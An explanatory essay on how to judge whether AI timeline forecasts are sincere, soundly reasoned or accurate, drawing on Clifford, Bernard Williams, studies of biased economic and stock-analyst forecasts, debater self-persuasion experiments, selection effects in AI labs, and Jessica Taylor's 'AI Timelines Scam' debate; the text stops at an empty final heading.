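# Judging whether AI timeline forecasts come from sound reasoning or from incentives

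## What it means for a forecast to be sincere, sound or accurate

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability, such as doing every job that people now do. Researchers, companies, charities and investors make these forecasts and use them to decide how urgent safety work is, which laws to push for and where to put money. Many forecasters stand to gain or lose depending on the date they name. A company that expects to build such a system within three years can raise capital more easily than one that expects it in forty. A critic known for calling AI overrated has a reason to prefer the later date. Readers who cannot redo these forecasts still have to decide how much to believe them.

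Accusations of self-interest are common. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the investor Michael Burry dismissed the call as "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argued that alarm makes the product look powerful and a slowdown holds back competitors. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), Andrew Ng, who founded the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists three motives for the companies' warnings: publicity, fundraising, and rules that would shut out free models. Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, had made a related charge against short timelines in 2019. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies.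 People who are not worried can have a financial interest too. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

These charges are about AI's dangers as much as its timeline, and they tend to conflate lying, self-deception and being wrong. Before distinguishing the three, it helps to define a timeline forecast.

### Dates, odds and milestones

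A timeline forecast assigns probabilities to the dates by which AI might reach a defined milestone. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 10% chance that by 2027 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2047. The median date of this forecast is therefore 2047, meaning that the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived by then. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully tell a newspaper that such AI might be here by 2027, or that it is probably more than twenty years off.

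The median year in a forecast can differ from the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 12%, 2029 10%, 2030 8% and 2031 6%, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. This difference caused confusion over "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the scenario as resting on 2027 being the most likely year for AI to automate coding. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

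The choice of milestone matters even more. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, and also when they could do all *occupations*. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two questions look almost identical, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the roughly seventy-year gap is hard to defend as a view about AI. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it, but they suggest that the cause may be the wording, or that people answering about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question also changed the answer. Respondents put even odds on the "all tasks" milestone 34 years out when the researchers named a year and asked for a probability, but only 17 years out when they named a probability and asked for the year.

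A forecaster can therefore shift a date by decades without lying. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, make a similar point about "artificial general intelligence", the milestone that companies name most often. They argue that the term has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit themselves. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and people can disagree about what counts as "most". The criticism is fair when a forecaster leaves the milestone vague, but weaker when the forecaster defines it precisely. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its "Automated Coder" milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People may dispute the choice of milestone, but they can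 more or less tell whether a company has reached it.

Forecasts usually have conditions too. The "all tasks" question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments impose such a slowdown and no such AI arrives in 2027, the forecast will not have failed.

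### Three questions about one forecast

A forecast is sincere if the forecaster believes it. An organisation has no single mind, so its forecast is sincere if the people responsible for it believe it. A forecast is sound if the forecaster formed the belief behind it from the evidence, using a method that tends towards truth. Accuracy is how closely forecasts match what happens.

The classic example of a sincere belief formed badly comes from *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the English mathematician Clifford. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about the ship, but an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has come through many storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes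 it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths and did not accept sincerity as a defence, because the owner had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

The owner's first reason has some merit. A record of safe voyages is some evidence about a ship, just as a trend that has held for years is some evidence about AI. But he was wrong to stop there, because he could have learned more from an inspection and preferred not to pay for one.

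Clifford then changed the story so that the ship arrives safely and goes on to make many more voyages. He said this would reduce the owner's guilt "not one jot", because the man had merely escaped being found out. Readers of forecasts may not care much about guilt, but the same point applies to trust. An owner who clears ships this way will be right about as often as old ships happen to float, so one safe arrival is a poor reason to trust his judgment about the next ship.

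Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it. Clifford's shipowner worked himself into his conviction "knowingly and willingly", whereas people who reason from motives usually do not notice that they are doing it. That may make them less blameworthy, but it does not make their conclusions more reliable.

Clifford's second, less quoted story applies to anyone who accuses a forecaster of bias, because an accusation of bad faith is also a belief that can be formed well or badly. In the story, agitators on an island sincerely believe that the teachers of an unpopular religion are stealing children, and they try to ruin the teachers. A commission finds the teachers innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained themselves. Clifford condemned the agitators exactly as he condemned the shipowner, and again said that it would make no difference if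 the charges had turned out to be true.

Clifford's rule that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence need not forbid timeline forecasts, even though nobody has sufficient evidence about 2040. Instead of believing or disbelieving, a forecaster can say 30% and spread the rest widely. Clifford himself allowed that it is often a duty to act on probabilities where the evidence does not justify belief. His shipowner put no probability on his doubts and let himself dismiss them. The rule was contested from the start. *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, by Bivona, traces to it the philosopher William James's reply, "The Will to Believe", which defended letting one's wishes settle some questions that evidence cannot.

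### Williams's two virtues

The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which names two basic "virtues of truth". Sincerity means that what people say reveals what they believe, and Accuracy means that they do their best to have true beliefs. Colin McGinn's review in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a cigarette executive. If the executive knows the evidence that cigarettes do harm and denies it, he fails at Sincerity. If he has wishfully ignored the best evidence and sincerely believes that cigarettes are harmless, he fails at Accuracy.

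Williams uses "Accuracy", with a capital letter, for a quality of inquirers. It covers the care they take, their resistance to wishful thinking, the methods they use, and their decisions about how much time and money to spend on finding things out. He noticed that people can easily persuade themselves they have looked hard enough when they really stopped for some other reason. All this belongs to what is called soundness above. Accuracy with a small letter is only the match between forecasts and events, and a person can have all of Williams's virtue and still make a wrong forecast. *Truth and Truthfulness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a villager who shouts that a bear is coming, with good reason to think so, when the thing approaching is an enemy in a bear suit.

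### How the answers combine in AI forecasts

Real cases are harder to classify than Clifford's, because Clifford could stipulate what the shipowner was thinking. Some of the examples below are therefore invented.

A researcher joins an AI company where all her colleagues expect human-level AI within three years. She finds the sceptics tiresome, stops reading them, and soon expects it within three years herself. A professor who has taught for two decades that neural networks are a dead end stops reading each new result at the first flaw he finds, and he expects nothing important before 2070. Both forecasts are sincere, but neither is sound. If human-level AI arrives in three years, the researcher's forecast will have been accurate, but she would have made the same forecast had the evidence pointed the other way. McGinn's example of this kind of luck is a man who convinces himself by wishful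 thinking that he will win the lottery, and then wins it.

Insincere forecasts can also come true. A founder who privately expects the milestone in 2032 may tell investors to expect it in 2028, and it may then arrive that year. An outsider who checks only the date will credit him with foresight, even though his private forecast was wrong.

Assurances of sincerity don't settle whether a forecast is sound. In Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, says "we really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone, and puts the chance above 10% within the decade. That directly addresses the suspicion that the warnings are marketing. Clifford would still ask how the belief was formed, since he granted from the start that the shipowner was sincere.

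A missed date shows that a forecast was inaccurate, but not whether the forecaster believed it or how they arrived at it. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who also ran an AI company, guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, records that this did not happen, and that in August 2026 Musk forecast superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027. Forecasters who name nearly the same date can still deserve quite different amounts of trust. Musk's second forecast is not far from that of Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached theirs through several extrapolations and a model whose assumptions others can inspect, while Musk's was one sentence on social media.

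A careful forecaster can still be wrong. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts in which even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November the group estimated, from a report by the evaluation organisation METR, that the factor was 1.7. Lifland and colleagues announced the surprise themselves and listed possible reasons why the model had been wrong. The model may have been badly built, but events with a 4% chance happen about one time in twenty-five, so one miss isn't enough to tell whether it was bad or just unlucky. Judging the accuracy of someone's probability forecasts therefore takes a scoring rule and many cases.

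Some forecasts prove accurate, at least over short spans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly right on tests of AI's ability to do AI research. Over longer spans, the verdict can depend on when one checks and which measure one uses. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, "AI 2027," in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found measured progress running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the same group calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

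### Choosing a belief, a statement or silence

Incentives can affect a forecast at more than one point between the evidence and the audience. The most obvious is the statement, since a person can assert a date that she does not believe. Williams argued that nobody can believe something just by willing it, because to see that a belief came from a wish is to see that it was not a response to how the world is. But wishes can shape belief indirectly. A person enjoys thinking of something, then enjoys thinking that it is true, and then comes to believe it. People can also cultivate a belief deliberately by putting themselves in circumstances where it will grow, as Pascal advised unbelievers to do about God. The invented researcher at the lunch table did much the same without planning to. Deliberate cultivation generally works only if the believer forgets how the belief began, or finds a story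 in which beginning that way led to the truth.

Statements can also mislead without being false. In Williams's example, a woman tells you that someone has been opening your mail, when she opened it herself. Her statement is true, but it leads you to believe that someone else did it. An advocate of urgent action can mislead in the same way by quoting only the 10% chance by 2027 from the 2023 survey, as can an advocate of patience who quotes only the survey's 2116 estimate.

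A forecaster may also stay silent. Kokotajlo wrote a forecast in 2021 that later looked like a roughly reasonable history of the years that followed, and he promised a sequel. OpenAI then hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was limited in how far he could speculate in public while he worked there, and the sequel did not appear until after he had left. Nobody had to change his mind or make him give a false date for the public to miss a forecast from someone well placed to make it. Keeping quiet is often innocent, and Williams counted refusing to answer among the honest alternatives to a lie. But when the people who stay silent mostly lean one way, the remaining forecasts will be skewed in the opposite direction.

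### Why a useful belief is not thereby a true one

The shipowner's confidence saved him the cost of an overhaul and let him watch the ship leave "with a light heart". It would have been just as useful to him if the ship had been sound, so its usefulness was no evidence of the ship's condition. Likewise, a belief that AI is near may help a company recruit and raise money whether AI is five years away or fifty, and a belief that it is far away may spare a government awkward decisions in either case. Williams quotes Nietzsche's phrase for this, "life is not an argument", meaning that a belief people need in order to live may still be false. He also recalls the Roman practice of offering grain to chickens before a battle. If the chickens ate, the troops took heart, which was a real benefit, but this was a poor way to predict who would win.

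Beliefs about when AI will arrive can affect the date, because people are building it. If investors believe that AI is near, they pay for more computers and researchers, and AI may arrive sooner as a result. But a forecaster can count the computers and researchers directly, and they will shorten her timeline by the same amount whether or not she welcomes them.

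## How incentives change forecasts, with or without lying

An incentive can change the date a forecaster publishes, the date she believes, who becomes a forecaster, or which arguments reach the public. Only a change to the published date requires anyone to be insincere. Much of the best evidence comes from studies of economists and stock analysts, because their forecasts can be checked every year and researchers have decades of them.

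### Publishing a date one does not believe

Strategic reporting means stating a forecast other than the one you believe for its effect on an audience, as when the founder who expected 2032 told investors 2028. Audiences also reward forecasters for standing out or seeming well informed, and these rewards can distort a forecast even when nobody cares whether the predicted date is early or late.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. The publicity goes to whoever names the right number, and forecasters who named the same number have to share it. A forecaster who publishes the number x can expect to earn

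base pay − s(μ − x)² + bP·f(x)/n(x)

where μ is the average outcome that everyone expects, f(x) is the chance that x happens, n(x) is the number of forecasters who chose x, and P is what the publicity is worth. The weights s and b stand for how strongly the employer rewards accuracy and publicity.

Suppose ten forecasters agree that an AI milestone has a 40% chance of arriving in 2030, 30% in 2035, 20% in 2040 and 10% in 2045. If employers pay only for accuracy, all ten publish the average, 2035. If employers pay only for publicity, and the forecasters who turn out to be right split it equally, four say 2030, three say 2035, two say 2040 and one says 2045. The forecaster who says 2045 has a 10% chance of getting all the publicity. Each of the four who say 2030 has a 40% chance of getting a quarter of it, which is worth the same, so nobody gains by switching. A newspaper reader would see experts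 disagreeing by up to fifteen years, although all ten believe the same thing. Seven of them would have published something other than their best estimate.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Industrial companies, which want forecasts for their own planning, differed by only 0.37. Departing from the average rarely improved accuracy, since the average forecast beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records over the whole period. The evidence is indirect, because independent forecasters may just be more overconfident than company economists. A firm's industry was also almost no help in predicting whether its forecasts would be higher or lower than average. But Laster and colleagues cite a study of exchange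 rates by the economist Takatoshi Ito, who found that forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito could not tell whether the forecasters did this deliberately.

A forecast of economic growth can be checked within about a year, but someone whose AI forecast is for 2045 may have retired before anyone can check it. The penalty for being wrong and the reward for being right then matter little, so the remaining incentive is to get attention now. Laster and colleagues call one version of this the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the card index of contacts. Journalists who want a range of views keep calling the same perennial optimists and pessimists, whether or not their forecasts turn out to be right.

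A forecaster who would rather look competent than famous is tempted to stay close to the consensus. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares a winner-take-all contest, where forecasts spread out too much, with a market that judges each forecaster's talent from the forecast and the outcome. If the market takes forecasts at face value, forecasters move them towards what everyone expected beforehand, because an unusual forecast is more likely to miss and a miss makes the forecaster look ignorant. If the market understands the forecasters' incentives, this bias disappears, but the forecasts become imprecise.

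Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators expected the truth, although the theory did not predict some of their behavior. The finding about evaluators suggests that assuming every early date is hype can encourage exaggeration. If readers routinely add five years to an executive's forecast, an executive who sincerely expects 2033 has a reason to say 2028.

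Neither of these theories gives forecasters a reason to prefer one direction. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, added such a bias to the same framework, drawing on the large literature about stock analysts, who forecast company earnings for brokerage houses that make money when clients buy shares. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts from 1983 to 2000 to see who moved to a more prestigious house. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely to move up. But with accuracy held equal, analysts who issued many optimistic forecasts were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. When an analyst's own house was underwriting the shares she covered, her chance of moving down depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

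This doesn't show that any analyst said something she did not believe. A brokerage that promotes optimists will fill up with optimists even if all of them are candid. Hong and Kubik recount a case at Merrill Lynch in the 1990s. Jonathan Cohen, who used valuation models, could not accept the figures that technology companies' managers gave out. He left, and the firm hired Henry Blodget, who could accept them.

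Better evidence of shading comes from analysts who cover banks, since those banks might one day hire them. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports that their first forecast of the year is relatively optimistic for a possible future employer and their last is relatively pessimistic, which presumably gives the bank an easy target to beat. They do not do this for banks that are unlikely to hire them. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts also bias forecasts to get private information from a company's managers. Writers and researchers who depend on AI companies for interviews, early access to models or their next job face a similar temptation.

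### Coming to believe one's own side

People who have to argue for a position often end up believing it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international debating tournaments, with 473 debaters and 19 motions. Organisers assign debaters to sides at random, so a consistent difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment. Debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely it was that certain statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. For a motion to regret free movement within the EU, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers raised a debater's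 chance of winning a cash prize, so debaters had a reason to report what they really thought.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that the two groups of debaters held the same beliefs on average before they knew their sides. After fifteen minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought the helpful facts were to be true. They also differed by 5.9 points in how likely they thought the motion's supporters were to win the parallel debates in other rooms, where a debater's own skill made no difference. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. They found that a debater's side had no clear effect on the split before the debate and a small effect afterwards.

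Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly narrow the gaps, and neither did raising the prize from €5 to €50. Among more experienced debaters, the effect on judgments of fact was about half as large, but the effect on confidence was just as large. The tournament judges predicted the effect fairly well, so knowing about it does not seem to do much to prevent it. The effect arose partly because debaters had put more work into arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when they judged the facts.

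The effect is fairly small. The judges, who had no side, gave answers about midway between the two groups, so each side had moved by only three or four points. The average effect in comparable laboratory studies was nearly five times as large. A shift of this size could not explain why one person expects human-level AI in 2028 and another in 2060. But the debaters had spent only 15 minutes on an assigned side, while a company's head of policy or a professional sceptic may argue the same side for years. The researchers could follow beliefs only for the two days of the tournaments, and most of the gap on facts was still there on the second day.

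People can also benefit from persuading themselves. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores. In an earlier laboratory experiment, which Schwardmann and van der Weele describe in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), people who learned that they could earn money by convincing others of their ability became more confident about how they had done on an intellectual test, even when betting their own money on it. Greater confidence made people more persuasive. A founder who really believes her 2028 forecast will probably raise more money than one who is pretending to. She would pass any test of sincerity, even though her need for money has affected her forecast.

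### Who joins the laboratory

A group's forecast can be skewed even if nobody in it has changed her mind. Suppose many people independently study the evidence on AI and estimate when it will reach some milestone. Their estimates are unbiased and follow a normal distribution centred on 2045, the date the evidence best supports, with a standard deviation of 10 years. A laboratory sets out to build this AI, and only people whose estimate is before 2035 think the laboratory is worth joining.

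The cut-off is one standard deviation below the average, so about 16% of people qualify. The height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off (0.242) divided by the share of people beyond it (0.159) gives the distance between their average and everyone's, which is 1.525 standard deviations, or 15.25 years. The average forecast among the laboratory's members is therefore about 2030, compared with 2045 for everyone.

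All the members are sincere, and they reasoned no worse than the people who stayed out. They also agree with one another more than they should. Their estimates have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 years, so a new recruit finds that nearly everyone around her expects the milestone at about the same time. The people outside average about 2048, only three years too late, because they far outnumber the members. Even without a sharp cut-off, members would still average about 2031 if the chance of joining halved with every five years' delay in a person's estimate.

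*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes this argument about real researchers. It uses a collection of past predictions in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Selection alone would not skew public predictions if every group were heard equally, but 29 of the 41 statements since 2000 came from AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that public predictions were probably too early, by something on the order of decades.

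The 18-year gap in the invented example is close to the real one, but this only weakly supports the theory because AGI researchers may have known more. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic members of the two groups differ by about five years and the least optimistic by at least sixty. This pattern would be expected if people with late dates stayed out of AGI research, but also if AGI researchers halved every waiting time, as people tend to when they plan their own projects. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers selection, over-optimistic planning and expertise, and concludes that all would produce similar-looking graphs.

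Newer surveys show smaller differences between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts together with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. However, the leaders of AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert.

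*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 survey, which asked about AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. If enthusiasts for AI had skewed the expert group, its dates should have been the earliest. Both groups may have been too cautious. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, and METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

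*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) included employees of AI companies as a separate group, alongside academic economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would come.

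A selected group can also be right. Epoch AI found that one such group's median forecasts on tests of AI research were mostly right, though the group was not representative of the public. Half of its members expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their success is stronger evidence that they can forecast the next year than that they are right about 2030, where their general outlook has more room to influence the answer.

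### True arguments for one side

Filtered evidence consists of true facts that someone has selected because they favour one conclusion. Suppose an organisation's researchers make six independent findings about AI progress. Three suggest that AI will reach some milestone before 2035, three suggest that it will take longer, and each should double the odds in the direction it supports. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all six findings will still be at even odds. But if the organisation publishes only the three that favour the early date, she will double her odds three times, to 8 to 1, and give the milestone an 89% chance of arriving before 2035. If it publishes only the other three, she will give it an 11% chance.

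A fact-checker would find no errors in either publication, and its writers may believe its conclusion. The reader goes wrong by treating the three findings as everything the researchers found. If she knew that the organisation always withheld findings that pointed the other way, she would learn much less from these three, because almost any large research effort will turn up three findings on each side.

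People often filter evidence without intending to mislead anyone. A press officer picks the steepest graph, and a columnist who thinks AI is overrated saves examples of chatbots failing. Laster and colleagues note that newspapers celebrate the year's best economic forecaster without singling out the worst, which keeps firms willing to take part in the surveys. Readers end up overestimating how good economic forecasters are.

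Summaries also leave things out. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a Forecasting Research Institute blog post about when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark omitted nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts made by people, but anyone can check the complaint by comparing the two documents. Omissions are harder to check when the missing material was never public. For example, a safety researcher who thinks that two known techniques would combine into something powerful may keep quiet to avoid speeding anyone up, and the public then misses an argument for short timelines.

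### Who gains from which date

Most organisations with a stake in AI have something to gain from either answer.

| Group | Possible gains from short timelines | Possible gains from long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, recruits, access to governments | Less pressure for regulation, calmer customers, no missed dates to explain |
| Safety nonprofits | Urgent donations, demand for their advice | Credibility with cautious officials, a case for slow work such as training researchers |
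| Academics | Grants, students, offers from industry | Protection against a backlash, continued value for their own approach |
| Sceptics with a public brand | Attention for a dramatic change of mind | Books, talks and interviews that depend on AI being overrated |
| Funders | A reason to spend now, credit for foresight | Support for slow projects they already back, distance from alarmists |
| Governments | A case for bigger budgets, new powers and racing a rival | An excuse to postpone decisions about jobs and regulation |

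A company's incentives can depend on its audience. An early date helps with investors but may worry a regulator, so the company has a reason to stress speed to investors and uncertainty to regulators.

The academics fear a repeat of the "AI winters", when funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after researchers had promised more than they could deliver. A professor who remembers one may play down a promising result to protect her students from the next. She is acting responsibly, but if many of her colleagues do the same, the public gets a forecast that is too late. Staff at a safety nonprofit can talk themselves into the opposite error for equally decent reasons, since warning too early seems to them a much smaller mistake than warning too late. That gives them a reason to act on a 10% chance, but no reason to raise their estimate to 50%.

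People in the same organisation can have different incentives. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors expect AI soon, while a colleague who has just begun an evening doctorate would prefer the world not to change much for a while. Some motives have nothing to do with money. A person with a serious illness may hope AI arrives in time to cure it, and a parent who is frightened of AI may hope it is a long way off.

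### Conformity and deference

Communities also reward agreement, whatever date they agree on. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts that departed from the consensus, even with accuracy held equal. A junior researcher in a laboratory where everyone says 2030 and a graduate student in a sceptical department have a similar reason to give the date their colleagues expect. Some will give that date without believing it, and others will come to believe it, for example because they stop reading people who disagree.

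Deferring to people who know more is often sensible. Laster and colleagues point out that moving towards other people's forecasts improves accuracy when a forecaster is learning from them, and reduces it when she only wants to look well informed. But even sensible deference makes it hard for an outsider to tell how much evidence a community has. Suppose one respected researcher spends a year on the question and arrives at 2032, and nine colleagues who have not studied it adopt her date. An outsider who hears ten experts say 2032 is hearing the result of one person's work, and any mistake the researcher made is in all ten forecasts. The researcher can also become overconfident when nine intelligent people agree with her, although none of them has told her anything new.

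## When a motive counts as evidence against a forecast

Nearly every forecaster has something to gain from predicting a particular date, so readers have to decide how much a motive should lower their trust. The fullest public argument about this began in July 2019, when Jessica Taylor published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam". Scott Alexander and several AI researchers disputed it in the comments, and the discussion was still going six years later.

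### Taylor's case

Taylor began with an organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret. A colleague called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. She then described several pressures that favour early dates.

One motive is money. Entrepreneurs who are optimistic about their projects raise more of it, and an AI project looks more valuable if AI is near. Taylor's example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union backed his Human Brain Project with 1.3 billion euros, by Taylor's figure, but the project never produced the simulation.

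Fear of a rival can bring in money too. In the late 1950s the US Air Force argued for building more long-range missiles by warning that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead, creating a "missile gap". Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over ten years trying to build AI from many processors doing logical deduction in parallel. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the US Defense Department started its own programme to develop intelligent machines. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. Taylor had heard similar reasoning in conversations about AI risk, where people said that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI carelessly, so more careful people had to build it first.

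Taylor also argued that the field punishes its critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" that the methods of the day would not produce human-level AI, and AI researchers at MIT began avoiding him at lunch. Her modern example was the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not by itself do things like reasoning. In 2018 Marcus pointed out on Twitter that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to agree with him. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, replied that Marcus could not claim credit for such a familiar point. Yann LeCun challenged him to stop making a career of criticism without offering practical alternatives, and a DeepMind researcher objected to him going to the press. Taylor noted that none of these replies showed Marcus was wrong. She argued that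 if only people with a rival plan may criticise, the prevailing story will survive whether or not it is true.

She expected readers to ask why she had not just assessed the technical arguments. She answered that outsiders cannot assess them in isolation, because social pressures influence which papers researchers write and which ones reach the public. The date also depends on what people choose to build.

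The title was stronger than the claims it introduced. Taylor accepted that deep learning was a major advance and that AI systems built for particular jobs might change the world within twenty years. She was not certain that AGI was more than twenty years away, and she wanted technical experts to keep judging technical arguments on their merits. She also said she was mainly describing motivated reasoning, along with a good deal of sincere confusion, rather than conscious lying. Yet she concluded that people were "being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

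### Whether the same essay could prove the opposite

Alexander replied that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Suppose someone called the Democratic Party a scam because many of its voters had Democratic parents or had seen its advertisements. The biases might be real, but the accusation would show little if the accuser never asked whether Republicans had the same ones. Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay for the other side. She agreed that people also feel pressure to hold mainstream views, including medium and long timelines, and said that this could be modelled too, though her essay had not tried to do so.

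Two AI researchers thought there was substantial pressure in favour of long timelines. Victoria Krakovna wrote that long timelines were the dominant view in the field, while people associated short ones with hype. Many researchers feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, and long timelines seemed more scientifically respectable to them. She listed statements by Bengio, LeCun and other prominent researchers that AGI was far away. Paul Christiano also thought that academic norms favoured long timelines, and that short ones attracted at least as much criticism. Another commenter pointed out that the most convenient position might be that AGI is very distant but practical uses of AI will be profound, because people who hold it get to work on something important without worrying about it.

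Other recollections support Krakovna and Christiano. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in the first post on her Substack that claiming human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to be bold. She cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Comfort does not explain why people would adopt a view that needed so much defence.

The exchange weakened Taylor's evidence about critics most. Lipton wrote that she had quoted him somewhat out of context. He was a friend of Marcus but considerably more sceptical about AGI, and he complained that Marcus sometimes spoke too optimistically about it arriving fairly soon. Taylor apologised and added a note. LeCun had also been telling the public that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines". He had told Marcus that people may criticise without offering an alternative, but cannot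 then take credit for a solution. So two of the people Taylor had quoted as examples of pressure towards short timelines were publicly defending long ones. She maintained that their standards for criticism still helped short timelines survive, whatever they believed.

That is possible, but it is hard to distinguish from the opposite theory. One commenter observed that AI researchers had attacked Dreyfus because they thought AI was close, but seemed to attack Marcus for suggesting that anyone serious thought so. If people can explain both reactions as protecting short timelines, it is hard to say what a field biased towards long ones would have done differently. In a later dispute about AI risk, a commenter argued that explanations from motive are easy to vary. People can say that developers exaggerate the danger to look important or play it down to protect their profits, and they can say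 the same about nuclear war or climate change.

A motive that stays the same also cannot explain why opinions change. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines spread through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of 2025 opinion moved back toward longer timelines, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. AI companies wanted investment throughout. That may have made every estimate earlier, but the swings must have come from new evidence or changing fashion.

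### Lies, scams and biases

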